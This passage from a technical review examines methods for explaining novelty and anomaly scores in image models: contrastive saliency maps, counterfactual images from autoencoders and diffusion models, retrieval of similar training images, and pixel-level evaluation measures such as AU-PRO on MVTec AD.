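To test whether surprising features cause errors, Hartley and colleagues took the images that VGG16 had misclassified and blanked out the regions that contributed most to the most surprising filter. For comparison, they blanked out regions chosen using ordinary gradients, which pass through all the filters. Their method corrected 5,116 errors (about 36%), and ordinary gradients corrected 4,554 (about 32%).

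These totals pool 44 settings, which combine four region sizes with 11 choices for the number of regions to remove. An image counts as corrected if any of the 44 attempts succeeded. The best single setting corrected 1,459 images (about 10% of the errors) with the surprising filter and 1,180 with ordinary gradients. The table shows some of the results for images divided into about 100 regions.

| Regions removed | Corrected using the surprising filter | Corrected using ordinary gradients |
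|---|---|---|
| 1 | 781 | 913 |
| 2 | 1,068 | 1,058 |
| 5 | 1,396 | 1,124 |
| 10 | 1,357 | 935 |
| 20 | 928 | 460 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 |

When only one region was removed, ordinary gradients did better than the surprising filter at all four region sizes. This suggests that the filter isn't good at finding the one region that causes an error, because a method that was should do best in that case. The filter had its clearest advantage when many regions were removed, possibly because ordinary gradients mark more of the object itself, so removing many regions destroys it.

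The last row counts 40 images as corrected even though about 100 of their 100 regions are blank. The network probably gives every blank image the same class, which happens to be the true class of those 40. These corrections are not evidence about surprise, and they show why the test needs a comparison with randomly chosen regions. Many errors are probably so narrow that almost any change to the image could reverse them.

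Hartley (2021), in *An Investigation into Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives another reason to want such a comparison. He tested a common measure of saliency maps, which counts how often a network becomes more confident when the pixels a map marks as unimportant are darkened. A meaningless map that darkened almost every pixel by 10% raised ResNet50's confidence on 24,094 of 50,000 images, compared with 20,103 for Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method. The average increase was much smaller with the meaningless map, but the measure doesn't account for the size of increases. He recommended that researchers stop using it.

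The method also needs the true class, both to choose the statistics and to check whether the prediction has been corrected. It can help a developer study labelled errors, but it can't correct predictions on new images.

### Why this class rather than another?

Many explanations of classifiers answer "why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class and Q is another class. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) ask why a network labels a picture "spoonbill" rather than "flamingo". They compute the network's loss with "flamingo" as the correct label and trace its gradient back to the last convolutional layer. They then weight each activation map by its average gradient and combine the weighted maps into a heatmap.

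For the usual cross-entropy loss, and a network that is nearly certain of P, this gradient is approximately

∇S_P − ∇S_Q

which is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. Features that support both classes equally cancel out. If pink feathers add 6 to both scores, while the neck adds 2 to the spoonbill score and takes 1 from the flamingo score, the feathers contribute 0 to the difference and the neck contributes 3. In the paper's example, the heatmap does highlight the neck.

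The foil here is what the network has learned about flamingos, rather than the spoonbills it was shown. If a spoonbill has a metal ring on its leg, and the ring isn't evidence for either bird over the other, the heatmap won't highlight it, but DEMUD could flag it as new. Hartley and colleagues' method compares the bird with other spoonbills, but would detect the ring only if it affected the spoonbill score.

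The choice of foil often makes little difference. A picture of a bull mastiff has 999 possible foils in ImageNet, and for most of them Prabhushankar and colleagues got the same result, the dog's face. Only similar breeds gave a more specific result, such as the snout when the foil was a boxer. The most relevant case for excess features is when Q is the same as P, because the heatmap then shows what keeps the network's confidence in P below 100%. In a picture of a dog and a cat, it highlighted the cat. Such a heatmap includes the competing classes that β leaves out.

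In *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) produce two maps to explain why a network chose class P rather than class Q. They alter the image slightly to lower the score for P and raise the score for Q, while keeping the other scores about the same. They then compare the network's features before and after the change to get a positive map of what supports P and a negative map of what would support Q. When they asked why the network chose flamingo rather than spoonbill, the positive map highlighted the body and the negative map highlighted the head.

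In their study, 100 students rated from 1 to 5 how well different maps convinced them of the network's result. The new maps averaged 4.34, compared with 4.02 for Grad-CAM. Being convincing is a questionable goal, though, since a map that convinces people of a wrong prediction does harm.

Two papers from 2025 develop this approach further. *Finer-CAM* compares the target class with similar classes to bring out fine details, and reports that subtracting one finished saliency map from another gives noisy results. *Divisive Decisions* subtracts the maps for the true and false classes before rescaling them, and uses the result to train two-class networks.

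### Newer comparisons with class statistics

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) seems to present the closest successor to Hartley and colleagues' method. The new method compares an image with its predicted class, so it doesn't need the true one. It calculates how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the prediction, then models the contributions for the class as a mixture of several Gaussians. The center of each Gaussian is a prototype, a typical way of arriving at that class. Subtracting the nearest prototype from the image's contributions shows which features the network overused or underused. For one flamingo, the network relied more than usual on water and less than usual on red.

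Multiple prototypes help when a class has several normal appearances. If half the flamingo pictures are close-ups and half are distant views, a single average represents neither group. The Gaussians also capture how features vary together, so the method can detect an unusual combination of features that are each within their normal range, which percentiles for separate filters can't do.

Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether weighting activations by the gradient helps to tell images of a class from images of related classes, such as other kinds of cat. Gradient times activation reached an AUROC of 70.4% to 78.3% on three networks, while average activation alone reached 55.8% to 60.8%. This supports Hartley and colleagues' choice of measure, but not the conclusions they drew from β.

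Using the predicted class risks comparing an image with those of the wrong class. For example, VGG16 classified a blurry picture from another dataset as "Windsor tie". The picture seemed normal for that class because many of the training pictures of ties had a low resolution, which made blur one of the expected features.

Class statistics can also reveal errors in the reference set. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) plots activations for the images of a class. Its 50 pictures labelled "tiger cat" formed two groups, one of which showed tigers. Dreyer and colleagues had found the same labelling error using their prototypes.

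*A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) simplifies the comparison by making each feature either on or off. It explains one misclassified bird by listing which of five important features were on, including a stout bill and yellow plumage. But a language model proposed the feature names after seeing only lists of classes, so the names may not match what the features respond to in the images. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) compares a misclassified image's features before and after an edit that corrects the prediction. No published work seems to have repeated the percentile method on current networks.

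A filter can also have a low activation because something else in the image suppresses it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, took the 100 images that most activated each filter in a network's last layer and pasted a small patch into one corner. In VGG19, random patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, but patches chosen because they activated the filter least lowered it to 0.94. The patch covered only a corner, so the original feature was usually still in the picture. An "expectation" filter may therefore indicate an unwanted addition, and training images that strongly activate the filter would not show what was added.

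Hesse and colleagues also showed that a network can use the absence of a feature as evidence for a class. They trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which a colorful patch appeared beside every benign lesion and no malignant one. They then used a standard technique to stop the network from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. It still recognized only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch, apparently because it had learned that malignant lesions don't have one. When they also penalized the patch's effect on the malignant score, this rose to 43%. To find such a dependence, they recommend computing a class's attributions on images from other classes, where the feature missing from that class is present and can be highlighted.

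## Showing the image as it would look if it were expected

A counterfactual image is a version of the original, altered until the model rates it as expected. For the granola package without labels, it would show the same package with two labels.

To make one, a program usually searches for the image x′ that minimizes

L(x′) = s(x′) + γ d(x, x′)

Here s is the novelty score, d is the distance from the original image x, and γ sets how much that distance counts. The first term makes the image more familiar and the second keeps the change small. If γ is too high, the novelty stays in the picture. If it is too low, the search can return a familiar image that has little in common with the original.

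In DEMUD's linear model, if s is the squared reconstruction error and d is the squared distance, the best x′ keeps a share γ/(1 + γ) of the residual. The daisy in the fruit example was (9, 5, 4), with a residual of (0, 0, 4). If γ is ⅓, its counterfactual is (9, 5, 1), and as γ shrinks toward zero the counterfactual approaches the reconstruction, (9, 5, 0). The counterfactual feature vector therefore adds little to what DEMUD already provides. Searching among images instead of feature vectors is more useful, because nobody then has to decode a residual that no photograph could have produced.

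Comparing two ordinary pictures also reveals kinds of novelty that residuals and maps handle badly. A feature missing from the original image appears as an addition in the counterfactual. For the Martian ground that was less red than expected, the counterfactual would show redder ground instead of the confusing green tint seen in the residual. The comparison also shows changes to the whole image, as when an overexposed photograph is placed next to a darker version.

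However, the viewer has to find the differences, and the pictures don't show how much each one mattered. If the leopard cub's counterfactual had stripes and no leaf, removing the leaf might account for most of the drop in the score or almost none of it. One way to find out would be to undo one change at a time and recompute the score, much as Lee did when he swapped blocks of an image to test Clef-flash.

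### Five ways to make an image familiar

In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) wanted to explain why an image classifier lacks confidence in a prediction. They raise a score called competency, which is the classifier's highest class probability multiplied by the probability that the image resembles the training images. The second probability comes from an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Low competency is therefore not quite the same as novelty, since a speed-limit sign that looks halfway between a 30 and an 80 could score low even if it contains nothing new.

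They compared five methods:

- Image gradient descent changes the pixels step by step to raise competency, with a penalty for visible change.
- Feature gradient descent also changes the pixels, but the penalty is for changing the classifier's feature vector.
- Reconstruction passes the image through the autoencoder once and uses whatever comes out.
- Latent gradient descent changes the autoencoder's code for the image to raise competency, then decodes it.
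- Latent nearest neighbor finds the familiar image with the most similar code and decodes that code instead.

One dataset showed a simulated lunar landscape, where the classifier identifies types of terrain, and the other contained photographs of seven German speed-limit signs. For each dataset, Pohland and Tomlin collected 600 low-competency images, 100 for each of six known causes. One cause was an unfamiliar object, such as an astronaut on the Moon or a 20 km/h sign. The other five were altered brightness, altered contrast, altered saturation, added noise and pixelation.

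In the table, success means that competency rose above the threshold. Visible change is measured as a perceptual distance from the original image. FID compares the statistics of a set of images with those of familiar images, and lower values mean more realistic images.

| Method | Success, lunar | Success, signs | Visible change, lunar | Visible change, signs | FID, lunar | FID, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
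| Original images | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10.81 | 29.79 |
| Image gradient descent | 80.00% | 98.33% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 12.39 | 83.64 |
| Feature gradient descent | 81.33% | 95.83% | 0.13 | 0.02 | 10.97 | 80.11 |
| Reconstruction | 88.67% | 74.67% | 0.59 | 0.49 | 2.63 | 8.65 |
| Latent gradient descent | 98.33% | 100.00% | 0.59 | 0.47 | 2.61 | 8.48 |
| Latent nearest neighbor | 99.50% | 91.33% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 2.50 | 9.18 |

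The two methods that change pixels directly kept the images close to the originals, but they often produced strange artifacts and generally left the cause of the problem in place. With image gradient descent, the signs looked almost the same as before, yet the cosine similarity between the classifier's features before and after was only 0.54. This is typical of adversarial examples, in which tiny pixel changes cause a network to make errors. An engineer may want to know that a nearly invisible change can raise the score, but a viewer can't learn from such an image what was unfamiliar in the original.

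The other three methods have an advantage in this test because their images come out of the same autoencoder that helps to define success, and the autoencoder can probably rebuild nearly everything in such an image. Even so, a quarter of the reconstructed signs failed, perhaps because the classifier remained unsure of them. The realism measure also favors latent nearest neighbor, because it compares the pictures with the same set of familiar images that the neighbors come from. A separate detector built on a different network would have been a better test.

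The pictures are better evidence. In the printed examples, the last three methods often corrected what made the image novel. Objects disappeared from the lunar scenes, overexposed images became darker, noise vanished, and the unfamiliar 2 on a 20 km/h sign turned into a familiar digit. But the pictures also differ a lot from the originals overall, probably in part because autoencoders lose fine detail. Measuring how much a familiar image visibly changes when it passes through the autoencoder would show how much of the difference to ignore.

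### A language model as the viewer

Pohland and Tomlin then tested whether the counterfactuals help to identify the cause of the classifier's low confidence. They described the classifier's training images to the 11-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2, a Meta language model that accepts images, and asked it to explain the low confidence in one sentence. They gave it either the original image alone or the original and a counterfactual side by side, and judged by hand whether each answer named the true cause. The ranges below cover the three methods that use the autoencoder.

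| Cause | Lunar, original alone | Lunar, with counterfactual | Signs, original alone | Signs, with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object or digit | 8% | 21–28% | 2% | 0–1% |
| Brightness | 1% | 7–10% | 4% | 12–21% |
| Contrast | 6% | 8–13% | 0% | 1–3% |
| Saturation | 1% | 7–14% | 0% | 11–14% |
| Noise | 6% | 73–82% | 10% | 64–74% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 77–87% | 98% | 81% |
| Average | 18.83% | 34.67–37.17% | 19.00% | 29.17–30.83% |

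Without a counterfactual, LLaMA did little better than the 16.7% it would have scored by always answering "pixelation". In two of the printed examples, it wrongly gave that answer for an overexposed sign and a noisy one. Most of the improvement with a counterfactual came from the noise images, so the averages make the benefit look broader than it is. Without those images, accuracy would have risen from 20.8% to between 21% and 23% on the signs, and from 21.4% to between 27% and 28% on the lunar images.

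Of the six causes, the unfamiliar digit is the closest to novelty in the ordinary sense, and the counterfactuals did not help at all with it. The request listed the seven speed limits in the training set, so LLaMA had the information to identify 20 as new. LLaMA also made errors that a counterfactual can encourage. For one image, it reversed the comparison and attributed the low confidence to low contrast when the contrast was too high. For another, which was oversaturated, it attributed the low confidence to a small blue object that wasn't there.

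Fine-tuning LLaMA on 3,000 more images per dataset, each with a ready-made explanation, raised average accuracy to between 95.67% and 100%. Accuracy was in this range with or without a counterfactual, and was slightly higher without one on the lunar images. But LLaMA had in effect learned to sort images into six known categories, which helps little when the cause is not among them. Pohland and Tomlin recommend repeating the test with people instead of LLaMA.

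### Several counterfactuals for one anomaly

An image can be unexpected in more than one way. Suppose the normal images are red digits of any kind and 1s of any color. A green 7 becomes normal if it is changed to a green 1 or a red 7, and a viewer who sees only one of these won't learn that the other change also works.

Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, trained a network to produce several counterfactuals for each anomaly. This network, the generator, takes an image, a target anomaly score between 0 and 1, and a number k that stands for a concept. In their experiments k was 1 or 2. The training rewards five things:

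- The new image gets the target score from the detector.
- It looks real to a second network that learns to spot generated images.
- It stays the same as the original if the original already has the target score.
- The generator can turn it back into the original when given the original's score.
- Another small network can tell from the two images which k produced the change.

The last reward makes the counterfactuals differ from each other, but the generator isn't given the concepts to use. On the colored digits, it found the intended ones, changing the shape for one value of k and the color for the other. A heatmap for the same kind of anomaly highlighted the seven's horizontal bar but did not show that the digit's color was wrong. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the heatmaps came from the network in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, a separate detector that may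 have relied less on color.

Liznerski and colleagues tested three detectors. The first is a classifier trained to separate normal images from a large collection of unrelated ones. The second, hypersphere classification, uses the same images but pulls the features of normal images toward one point and pushes the rest away. The third is the deep one-class model, which trains on normal images only. The table shows results for the first detector. In the first and third rows, the normal class is a single digit or type of object. All values are AUROCs except those in the last column.

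| Dataset | Normal images vs. counterfactuals (50% is ideal) | Detector trained on normal images | Detector trained on counterfactuals instead | Distance from normal images (anomalies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 72.0% | 97.7% | 91.3% | 43% |
| Colored digits | 55.6% | 97.1% | 80.6% | 56% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 47.5% | 96.0% | 59.0% | 116% |
| Traffic signs | 50.2% | 94.3% | 90.1% | 110% |

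For the photographs, the detector could not tell the counterfactuals from normal images. But a new detector trained on the counterfactuals was only slightly better than chance, so they were poor substitutes for real photographs of the normal class. Apparently the generator had added little beyond what the detector checks for. With hypersphere classification, the photographs' last value was 300%, so by this measure the counterfactuals were three times as far from normal images as the anomalies were. This is hard to reconcile with Liznerski and colleagues' summary, which describes the counterfactuals for these two detectors as mostly as realistic as the anomalies.

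A weak detector can make the first measure meaningless. The deep one-class model separated real anomalies from normal images with an AUROC of only 55.4%. Its score of 54.6% on the photographs is close to ideal, but leaving every anomaly unchanged would have given about the same score. Liznerski and colleagues report that some of its counterfactuals were copies of the anomaly.

The small network identified the right k for 86% to 99% of the first detector's counterfactuals. This shows that the two pictures differ, but the difference may not be a reason for the anomaly. When ships were the normal class, the generator mainly varied the background, turning the same object into ships on different-colored water. In other cases, it changed both the color and the shape of a digit when changing either would have been enough.

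Counterfactuals can still help diagnose a detector. Liznerski and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the normal colored digits from anomalies that were all blue. Its AUROC on anomalies of all colors was 75%, compared with 98% for the detector trained on unrelated images. Its counterfactuals looked roughly normal for a blue zero but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight, which suggests the classifier had learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly. The lower AUROC had already revealed a problem, and the counterfactuals suggested its cause. The pictures alone would have been ambiguous, since a badly trained generator can also produce odd ones.

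None of these datasets contains small defects like the dents and scratches in factory images, which Liznerski and colleagues leave to future work.

### Making exceptional features normal

Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, choose the features to change before making the picture. Their method, PIECE, explains a classifier's decision by comparison with a second class. In their main example, a network read a handwritten 8 as a 3, and the second class is 8. PIECE works like this:

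1. Collect the training images that the network classifies as 8. For each feature in its last hidden layer, record how often the feature is active and how its values are distributed when it is.
2. Call a feature of the new image exceptional if its value has a probability below 0.05 among those 8s.
3. Replace each exceptional value with the expected one, but only if this raises the score for 8.
4. Find a picture whose features match the corrected list. A generator trained on the same dataset draws the candidates, which keeps them realistic.

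Suppose one feature is active in 98% of 8s, with an average value of 3, and supports the class. In the misread digit, the feature's value is 0. Only 2% of 8s have this feature inactive, so PIECE changes the value to 3. A second feature also has a value of 0, but it is inactive in 30% of 8s, so PIECE doesn't change it.

PIECE goes further than Hartley and colleagues did with excess and missing features, because it shows the viewer the image with those features corrected. Its 5% threshold is much looser than theirs, though, and would lead it to correct roughly one feature in twenty even in a typical 8. The counterfactual may therefore become more like an average 8 in ways unrelated to the error.

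Kenny and Keane compared PIECE with four methods that look for small changes, using 163 handwritten digits. The features of PIECE's pictures were 0.41 from the nearest training image on average, compared with 0.99 to 1.03 for the other methods. A simple classifier trained only on PIECE's pictures kept 69% of its usual accuracy, compared with 35% to 44% for the others. The network's average confidence in the new class was 0.99, compared with 0.50 to 0.62, but this result is less impressive because two of the other methods stop as soon as the predicted class changes, when confidence is naturally around a half. On 60 small photographs the distance gap was narrower, at 1.17 compared with 1.48 and 1.50.

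To explain novelty, one could replace the class statistics in step 1 with those of the reference set. But PIECE begins by finding a generator input that reproduces the original image, which may be impossible if the image contains something the generator never learned to produce.

### Retrieving a real image

A system can avoid invented content by showing the most similar images from its training set. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, retrieve two groups: the nearest images of the class that the network predicted, and the nearest images of every other class. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it classified as a 3. The retrieved 3s didn't look much like the 8, and the closest image from any class was a 2, which didn't match either. The network also classified an oddly written 5 as a 0, but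 the closest images were 5s and clearly resembled it. A viewer could conclude that the 8 is a new kind of object and the odd 5 is an unusual example of a known kind.

The detector itself uses distances to other classes. For each class y that the network did not predict, it finds a nearby feature vector c_y that the network would assign to y. The score is

the average over y of ‖c_y − x‖ / ‖x − m‖

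where x is the image's feature vector and m is the mean of the training set. A low score means the image is unfamiliar, because unfamiliar images tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes. With one way of finding c_y, ordinary images from CIFAR-10 averaged 0.14 and photographs of house numbers averaged 0.07. The detector's average AUROC was 93.50% on CIFAR-10, about level with the best of eight older methods, and 97.05% on the 100-class version, where the best of them reached 82.90%.

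These results support the score, but Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that only case studies support the retrieved examples. On the digits used in those case studies, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar digits also accepted 44% of unfamiliar ones. The "counterfactual" is also different here, because it belongs to another class and need not be an expected version of the same image.

Retrieved images can differ from the original in irrelevant ways. In the fruit example, the nearest fruit to the daisy is (8, 6, 0), and the difference is (1, −1, 4). A viewer would notice that the daisy is yellower and less round, but the linear model counts neither as novel. With photographs, the background, lighting and viewpoint will usually differ too. Showing several neighbors should help, because a difference from all of them is more likely to matter than a difference from one. Pohland and Tomlin's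 latent nearest neighbor has the drawbacks of both approaches, since it retrieves a different image and then blurs it through a decoder.

### Repairing images with diffusion

Diffusion models can keep more of the original image. The usual method adds a moderate amount of noise to the image and then removes it with a model trained only on normal images. *Normality-Preserving Continual Industrial Anomaly Detection via Orthogonal LoRA Banks* (2026) does this with a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to normal products, which tends to replace defects with normal structure. The difference between the original and the repaired image serves as an anomaly map. As with an autoencoder, this works only if the model reconstructs defects badly. *One-Step Diffusion with Inverse Residual Fields for Unsupervised Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) states this assumption explicitly.

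The amount of noise has much the same role as γ. Too little leaves the defect in place, while too much makes the model replace normal details as well, and in a brain scan it may draw anatomy that isn't the patient's. Lawry Aguila, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models*, therefore trained a model on pairs of scans, each pair showing a healthy brain and the same brain with an artificial lesion. Their model learns to go directly from the scan with the lesion to the healthy one, so it doesn't have to recover the anatomy from noise.

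The researchers had the healthy original for each artificial lesion, so they could check what the repair preserved. They used a standard program to outline brain regions on the original and repaired scans, then measured how well the outlines overlapped using the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match. In one dataset, the score for the cerebral cortex was 0.86, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary diffusion model. On scans of real strokes, the maps made from the repairs scored 0.48 against outlines drawn by hand, while three other methods scored 0.24 to 0.26. These scores use the best threshold for each scan, so a fixed threshold would do worse. The artificial lesions were based on the outlines of real strokes, so the model had learned what sort of thing to remove and might leave an unforeseen kind of abnormality in place.

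Such repairs show what is expected under the diffusion model. To explain another detector's score, they would also have to lower that score. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) may offer a starting point, since image regressors, like novelty detectors, output a number instead of a class.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) demonstrates a risk of training a generator to change a detector's score, using six detectors for surveillance video. The system describes each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, removes part of the graph, and has a diffusion model regenerate the video's features without that part. Removing the chains of events that led to an outcome lowered the detectors' AUROC by 4.23 to 6.78 points, while removing the same number of random items changed it by little more than a point in either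 direction.

That diffusion model had learned only to reconstruct features. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev also trained it to make the important removals stand out, removing random items lowered the detectors' scores by between 9.56 and 42.48 points, and removing important items lowered them clearly more for only one of the six detectors. The model was now disturbing the features whatever they removed. Training had influenced the first version too, because the network that encodes the graph had learned to separate important removals from unimportant ones. Without that training, neither kind of removal had much effect.

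Liznerski and colleagues' generator and Pohland and Tomlin's latent gradient descent both directly optimize the score they are supposed to explain, so they could have a similar problem. A simple check would be to score each counterfactual with a second detector that wasn't used to make it. If only the first detector's score falls, the change probably exploits a quirk of that detector rather than removing anything a person would call new.

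## Testing explanations on images whose novelty is known

The easiest way to test whether an explanation marks the right thing is to use images whose novel content is already known. That knowledge usually comes from one of three sources, each of which gives only part of the correct answer. Annotators can draw masks that outline the pixels of a defect. Experimenters can plant a change in an ordinary image. Datasets can include attribute labels that describe the novelty in words, such as "crack" or "top left".

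### Scoring a map against a mask

In the standard test of anomaly maps, a detector learns from defect-free images and then makes a map for each test image. A program compares that map with a mask that a person drew. A close match shows that the map marks what the person considers defective.

The program picks a threshold t, treats every pixel with a map value of at least t as marked, and calculates two shares:

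false positive rate = marked normal pixels / all normal pixels

true positive rate = marked defective pixels / all defective pixels

Lowering the threshold t marks more pixels. Plotting the share of defective pixels marked against the share of normal pixels marked, as t varies, gives a curve. The area under it is the pixel-wise AUROC, which equals the probability that a random defective pixel has a higher value than a random normal one, with ties counting half.

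This measure favors large defects. If a test set has one defect of 900 pixels and another of 100, a map that marks only the first has a true positive rate of 90%. Per-region overlap (PRO) instead calculates the marked share of each defect separately and averages the shares, which gives this map 50%. The usual summary is

AU-PRO = (1/U) × the area under the overlap curve for false positive rates from 0 to U

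where U is normally 30%.

Both measures can give a poor map a high score when the defect is tiny. *AnomalyVFM* (2026) describes 10,000 artificial training images in which the anomaly covers 2.52% of the image on average and 0.28% at the smallest. Take an image of 100,000 pixels with a scratch of that smallest size, 280 pixels. Suppose the map gives its highest values to a harmless reflection of 3,000 pixels, its next highest to the scratch, and low values to everything else. An inspector would look at the reflection first, which is more than ten times as large as the scratch. The scores are:

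| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Pixel-wise AUROC | 97.0% |
| AU-PRO, U = 30% | 90.0% |
| AU-PRO, U = 5% | 39.8% |
| Best possible F1 | 15.7% |

The AUROC is high because the scratch scores higher than 96,720 of the 99,720 normal pixels, most of which are easy to rule out. The pixel-level F1 is low because any threshold that marks the scratch also marks the reflection, so only 280 of the 3,280 marked pixels are defective.

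In *AUPIMO*, Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues (2024) give a real example from the pill images in MVTec AD. The best detector for pills had a pixel-wise AUROC of 98.7% and an AU-PRO of 96.7%, yet its map for one normal pill had higher values than its map for a defective one. Their alternative measure uses only thresholds at which the map marks, on average, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 pixels of the normal images. Each defective image's score is the average share of its defective pixels marked at those thresholds. If the reflection in the earlier example also appeared on normal products, the scratch would probably score zero.

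### Current detectors on harder images

By 2025, leading detectors often differed by less than one percentage point on the older benchmarks. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced eight harder inspection tasks with transparent and overlapping objects, extremely small defects and changes in lighting. The best detectors tested had an average AU-PRO below 60%. MVTec, the company behind the dataset, keeps the masks for part of the test images private and scores submissions on its own server, which makes it harder to tune a detector to those masks.

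Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained a recent detector on both the old and the new dataset. INP-Former summarizes the normal content of each image in a few vectors, called prototypes, and uses them to reconstruct the image's features. These are its results with the default six prototypes, in percent:

| Measure | MVTec AD | MVTec AD 2 (public test images) |
|---|---|---|
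| AUROC for whole images | 99.67 | 63.39 |
| Pixel-wise AUROC | 98.45 | 87.98 |
| AU-PRO, U = 30% | 94.95 | 54.86 |
| AU-PRO, U = 5% | not reported | 26.67 |

The maps locate defects badly despite a pixel-wise AUROC of 88%, as the stricter AU-PRO shows. For drink cans, AU-PRO was 1.17%. On wall plugs, INP-Former had a pixel-wise AUROC of 83.84%, but its AUROC for whole images was 46.06%, meaning that it gave defective images lower anomaly scores than normal ones more often than not.

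Which version scored higher also depended on the measure. Six prototypes had a slightly higher pixel-wise AUROC than one prototype (87.98% against 87.68%), but one prototype had the higher AU-PRO at 5% (32.12% against 26.67%). The MVTec AD 2 results come from a single training run per setting, so the small AUROC difference may be due to chance. One prototype also scored higher on the stricter measure on the hidden test images.

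Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) report better results in *SuperADD* with a detector that stores DINOv3 features of normal image patches. Its average F1 was 57.42% on the hidden images with familiar lighting and 54.35% on those with mixed lighting. The best of the six earlier detectors they list reached 53.81% and 51.43%. F1 varied widely between objects, from 88.47% on fabric to 11.59% on cans, and the score for cans fell to 0.38% with mixed lighting. The detector also tended to miss defects in which something was absent, such as an empty vial.

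Scores are low on other datasets too. *Kaputt* (2025) found that anomaly detectors and vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, reached an AUROC of at most 56.96% on a set of defects from retail logistics, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When detection is this weak, it is a bigger problem than the accuracy of the map.

### A mask is not the truth about the model

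A mask records where a person sees a defect, but the detector may have based its score on something else. Suppose a factory photographed all its scratched bottles late in the day, when a shadow fell across the table, and a detector gives these images high scores because of the shadow. In one of these images, the bottle fills 30,000 of the 100,000 pixels, the scratch 280 and the shadow 5,000.

A faithful map marks only the shadow. Its pixel-wise AUROC is 47.5%, slightly worse than a blank map's. Another program marks the whole bottle without using the detector. Its map explains nothing about the detector's decision, but its AUROC is 85.1% because the scratch is on the bottle and 70% of the image is outside it. With AU-PRO at 5%, the whole-bottle map scores only 8.4%, but the faithful map scores zero. A stricter measure therefore lowers the scores of vague maps without raising those of faithful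 ones.

The Clever Hans studies showed that models sometimes reach the right verdict from the wrong pixels. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) provides related evidence from a version of MVTec AD with the same defects and masks but random textures as backgrounds. On this version, the performance of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed. Varied backgrounds therefore disturb these detectors, but the drop doesn't prove that they relied on the plain backgrounds in the original images, since a busy background could simply add false alarms.

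Tidying a map can also make it match a mask better while reflecting the detector less faithfully. Roming and colleagues join nearby marked regions and fill enclosed holes before they calculate F1. This probably helps an inspector, because defects tend to be solid shapes, but a filled pixel may have had a normal distance to the memory. Someone studying the detector would want the map from before that step.

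### Planting a change

An experimenter can learn more about the model from a planted novelty if they keep the original image. They score an ordinary image, make one change at a known place, score it again and compare the explanations. Since nothing else differs, the change must have caused any difference in the score.

Suppose a detector gives a photograph of a bolt a novelty score of 2. Adding a dark spot raises the score to 7, while adding a slight blur instead raises it only to 2.1. A faithful explanation should mark the spot, because it accounts for 5 of the 7 points. It should give the blur very little weight, even if every viewer notices it, because the blur added only 0.1. An answer key that listed the blur as the novelty would wrongly penalize the explanation for this.

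Most benchmarks do not allow this comparison. *ISP-AD* (2025) lists the defects in MVTec AD as manually generated, so MVTec AD's masks also mark planted changes. But the dataset has no photographs of the damaged objects from before they were damaged, so nobody can calculate how much the damage changed the score. The brain scans with artificial lesions, by contrast, came with their healthy originals.

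Planting a known change also works when the change affects the whole image. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026) describes a test that adds noise, blur or a change in brightness or contrast to the normal images and leaves the defective ones clean. If the detector then separates the two groups less well, the photographic change is the cause. The test was designed for detection, but the same images could test explanations, since the correct answer for each is a property of the whole picture. Pohland and Tomlin used their six planted causes to test explanations when they judged LLaMA's sentences.

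Pasting an object into an image can introduce changes that the experimenter did not intend. A pasted screw, for example, has sharp cut edges, and the detector might respond to those instead of the screw. A simple control would be to paste in a piece of ordinary background with the same outline. If the score rises as much as it did for the screw, the edges are probably the reason. Experimenters can also plant only the changes they think of, so good results on these may not carry over to unforeseen novelty.

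### Checking explanations in words

Attribute labels, unlike masks, can test whether an explanation names the right property, such as the lines on the daisy's petals rather than their color.

Vision-language models now give such explanations in free text, which is hard to score automatically. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address this in *AnomalyJev* by reducing each explanation to a few claims and checking them against a dataset's labels. They asked every model the same questions: whether the product has a defect and, if so, what type and where.

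A small language model with 0.8 billion parameters then extracts the claims. It receives the explanation but not the image or the labels, and answers 15 fixed questions about the text. One is whether the text reports a defect, and another is which type, from a list for that product. Nine are about the location, one for each cell of a 3-by-3 grid laid over the image, and one more is whether the text gives a location at all. The other three don't affect the scores. For each question, the model compares a vector for every option with a vector for the decision and picks the best match, so its answer is always one of the options.

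The check uses fixed rules. The verdict has to match the image's label, and the type has to match the defect's label. A location counts as correct if any cell named in the text overlaps the mask. As described, this rule would accept an answer that named all nine cells.

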